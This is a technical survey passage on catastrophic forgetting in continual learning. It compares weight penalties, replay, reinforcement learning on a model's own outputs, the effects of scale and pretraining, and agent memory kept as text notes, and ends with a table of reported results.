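Storing all the sensor data is often impractical in high-volume manufacturing. ReCL, a method described by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, instead uses the trained model itself as a memory of old data. Its developers report large improvements on public image datasets and on data from Bosch.

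Weight penalties do not require old examples during later training, but someone has to choose the penalty's strength. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) covers image classification, forecasting, image generation and language models, and its archive contains 635 tuning runs. Its comparison across these domains uses settings chosen with the same metrics it reports, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new tasks. The paper also includes a held-out evaluation that avoids this problem.

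### What an ideal learner would have to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, give a theoretical reason why replay often does better than weight penalties. They start with a pass mark for each task, such as a maximum loss. Let *S* with the subscript *t* be the set of all weight settings that pass on task *t*. An optimal learner must choose weights *θ* that pass on every task so far:

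$$\theta_t\in S_1\cap S_2\cap\cdots\cap S_t$$

The learner receives one task at a time. It can carry forward its current weights and other stored information, such as replay examples, importance values or frozen copies of old networks.

The two-weight model shows why the current weights are not enough. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), so any two weights that add up to 2 solve it. Suppose the learner chooses (1, 1). If task B then requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0), the only weights that solve both tasks are (3, −1). If B requires 5 instead, they are (5, −3). The learner cannot find either solution from the weights (1, 1) alone, because they don't show which other weights would have solved A. It has to remember the whole line of solutions, for example by storing A's single example.

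Knoblauch and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They group together weight settings that pass exactly the same possible tasks. An optimal learner must store enough information to recover at least one setting from every group that passes all the earlier tasks, because a future task might require any of those groups. They call this perfect memory, and it does not require storing every old example.

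Elastic weight consolidation does not reach the joint solution, (3, −1), even in the two-weight model, because it uses one importance value per weight, which cannot describe a line on which one weight rises as the other falls. A penalty based on the full Hessian would lead to that solution. But for a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

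The proof assumes that the learner must succeed on every possible sequence of tasks from some range. It also assumes that, for each group of equivalent settings, some sequence would leave that group as the only solution. Real tasks may be much more limited, and a small drop in performance may be acceptable, so the theorem does not show that practical continual learning needs perfect memory. Isolation also requires memory, since the frozen columns of a progressive network are stored information.

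The paper also argues that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Its simplest example is a linear model that must keep its error on every data point within a fixed limit. This example is doubtful, because a learner that stores the data points only has to satisfy linear inequalities, which linear programming can do in polynomial time. Fitting a neural network can be NP-hard in the worst case, but that is true even with a single dataset, so the hardness result is less informative about forgetting than the memory result.

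### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning can reduce forgetting without storing old examples or separating parameters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The experiments used language models learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, as well as a robot-control model. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less.

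Their explanation is that reinforcement learning favours correct answers that the model is already likely to give. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question:

| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After copying unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in its usual style | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| Correct, in an unfamiliar style | 1% | 3% | 100% |
| Wrong | 69% | 0% | 0% |

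Both trained models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 1.2 after reinforcement learning and 4.6 after copying the unfamiliar answers. In the experiments, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task.

Another experiment suggests that the size of this change matters more than the training algorithm. In a small image-classification problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This may help explain why a developer would distil specialists into a model using that model's own answers, as DeepSeek did for *DeepSeek-V4*.

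Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, and the model must sometimes produce an answer that earns it. The weights also remain shared, so the protection against interference is only approximate. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that it can fail when rewards conflict.

### Size and pretraining

Widening the small networks in the earlier experiments did little to reduce forgetting, but size can matter after pretraining. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in 2022 that large pretrained image models forgot much less than models trained from scratch, and that forgetting decreased further as the models and their pretraining datasets grew. They attributed this to pretrained models representing different classes more distinctly, so that updates for one class interfere less with the others.

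Results for language models are less consistent. Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They suggested that the larger models may have lost more because they performed better initially. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a single adapter forgot less in the larger of two models, but that model also trained for more passes over the data.

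More pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B before and after instruction training. Afterward, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change. This explanation fits the finding by Watts and colleagues that a final stretch of pretraining aimed at flat regions reduced forgetting in a similar model.

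Larger models and more pretraining may therefore reduce the need for isolation without removing it. A model that is larger or pretrained on more data will not necessarily forget less during a particular kind of fine-tuning.

### Storing experience as text

An agent, a language model that carries out tasks using tools, can learn without changing its weights by saving useful experience as text notes and adding the relevant ones to the prompt for later tasks. New notes cannot erase anything in the weights, but they can still interfere with performance, because the agent may retrieve irrelevant notes that crowd out useful ones, and good notes become harder to find as the collection grows.

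Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, measured this interference in an agent that repaired code. They kept the stored instructions and attempted repairs the same, and changed only which instructions the agent could retrieve. Restricting it to instructions from the same family of tasks raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

A repeat of the comparison used 27 pairs of task sequences in random order. Separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than not updating it. Isolation helped even though the weights were frozen, but it again required identifying the type of each task.

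*Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes another system, which stored definitions and reporting conventions for answering questions about company data. Learning from earlier questions raised its correct answers on 146 new questions from 20 to 53. After it also learned from the new questions, its correct answers on the 353 earlier ones fell from 269 to 261, a BWT of −2.3 points. Without a check on which proposed entries to store, the system answered only 29 of the new questions and 207 of the earlier ones correctly.

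*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reuse experience in coding, research and language tasks. Memory designs differed clearly on sequences built so that earlier solutions or evidence would be useful for later tasks. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A benchmark with little reusable experience can therefore make good and bad memory systems look alike.

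Keeping more of the original record may work better than summarising it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, and found that keeping the previous conversation in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems. But the model must then reprocess the old text for each new task, and the text eventually becomes too long for even a large prompt.

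### The remedies side by side

Few tests compare isolation with other remedies with both parameters and compute matched. Van de Ven and colleagues came close. Their separate networks had about the same total size as their monolithic network and trained for the same number of steps, although replay also processed stored images at each step. BAR had more than three times as many parameters as the retrained model it was compared with, and scored slightly lower.

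Forgetting scores from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between tasks. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* cites a study in which moving these boundaries changed the measured forgetting, even though the data, model and training budget stayed the same. In another study it cites, dividing a collection of facts by type of relation produced about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting than dividing it at random. The table therefore compares each remedy with a particular alternative and does not rank the remedies against one another.

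| Remedy | What it needs | What it protects | Strongest test | What the test matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters for each task | Task label at use; spare or extra parameters | Old parameters, exactly | 76.8% accuracy, against 76.4% with replay (van de Ven and colleagues) | Parameters and number of training steps |
| Routing to experts | Extra parameters; usually no task label | Experts that receive little new data | BWT of −4.5 with separate routing, against −9.3 with an enlarged ordinary mixture (Chen and colleagues) | Parameters, approximately |
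| Sparse memory updates | Memory layers; background text | Memory slots in general use | 11% loss on old questions, against 71% with LoRA (Lin and colleagues) | New learning, approximately |
| Separately trained experts | Data sorted by subject; some old data; extra parameters | Each expert from the others' training | Overall score of 49.1, against 50.5 after retraining (Morrison and colleagues) | Neither parameters nor compute |
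| Replay | Old data or a way to generate it | Performance on the replayed material | English loss up by 0.037, against 1.055 without replay (Thérien and colleagues) | Parameters |
| Weight penalties | Importance values; usually task boundaries | Important weights, approximately | 76.3% accuracy with labels, against 61.4% with ordinary training; almost no benefit when the label had to be inferred (van de Ven and colleagues) | Parameters and number of training steps |
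| Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs | A reward and some initial success | Behaviour close to the original, approximately | Less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Parameters and new learning |
| Experience stored as text | Storage and retrieval; sometimes a task label | All the weights | Average performance of 0.816 with separate memories, against 0.713 with a shared one (Cheng and colleagues) | Stored instructions and attempted repairs |
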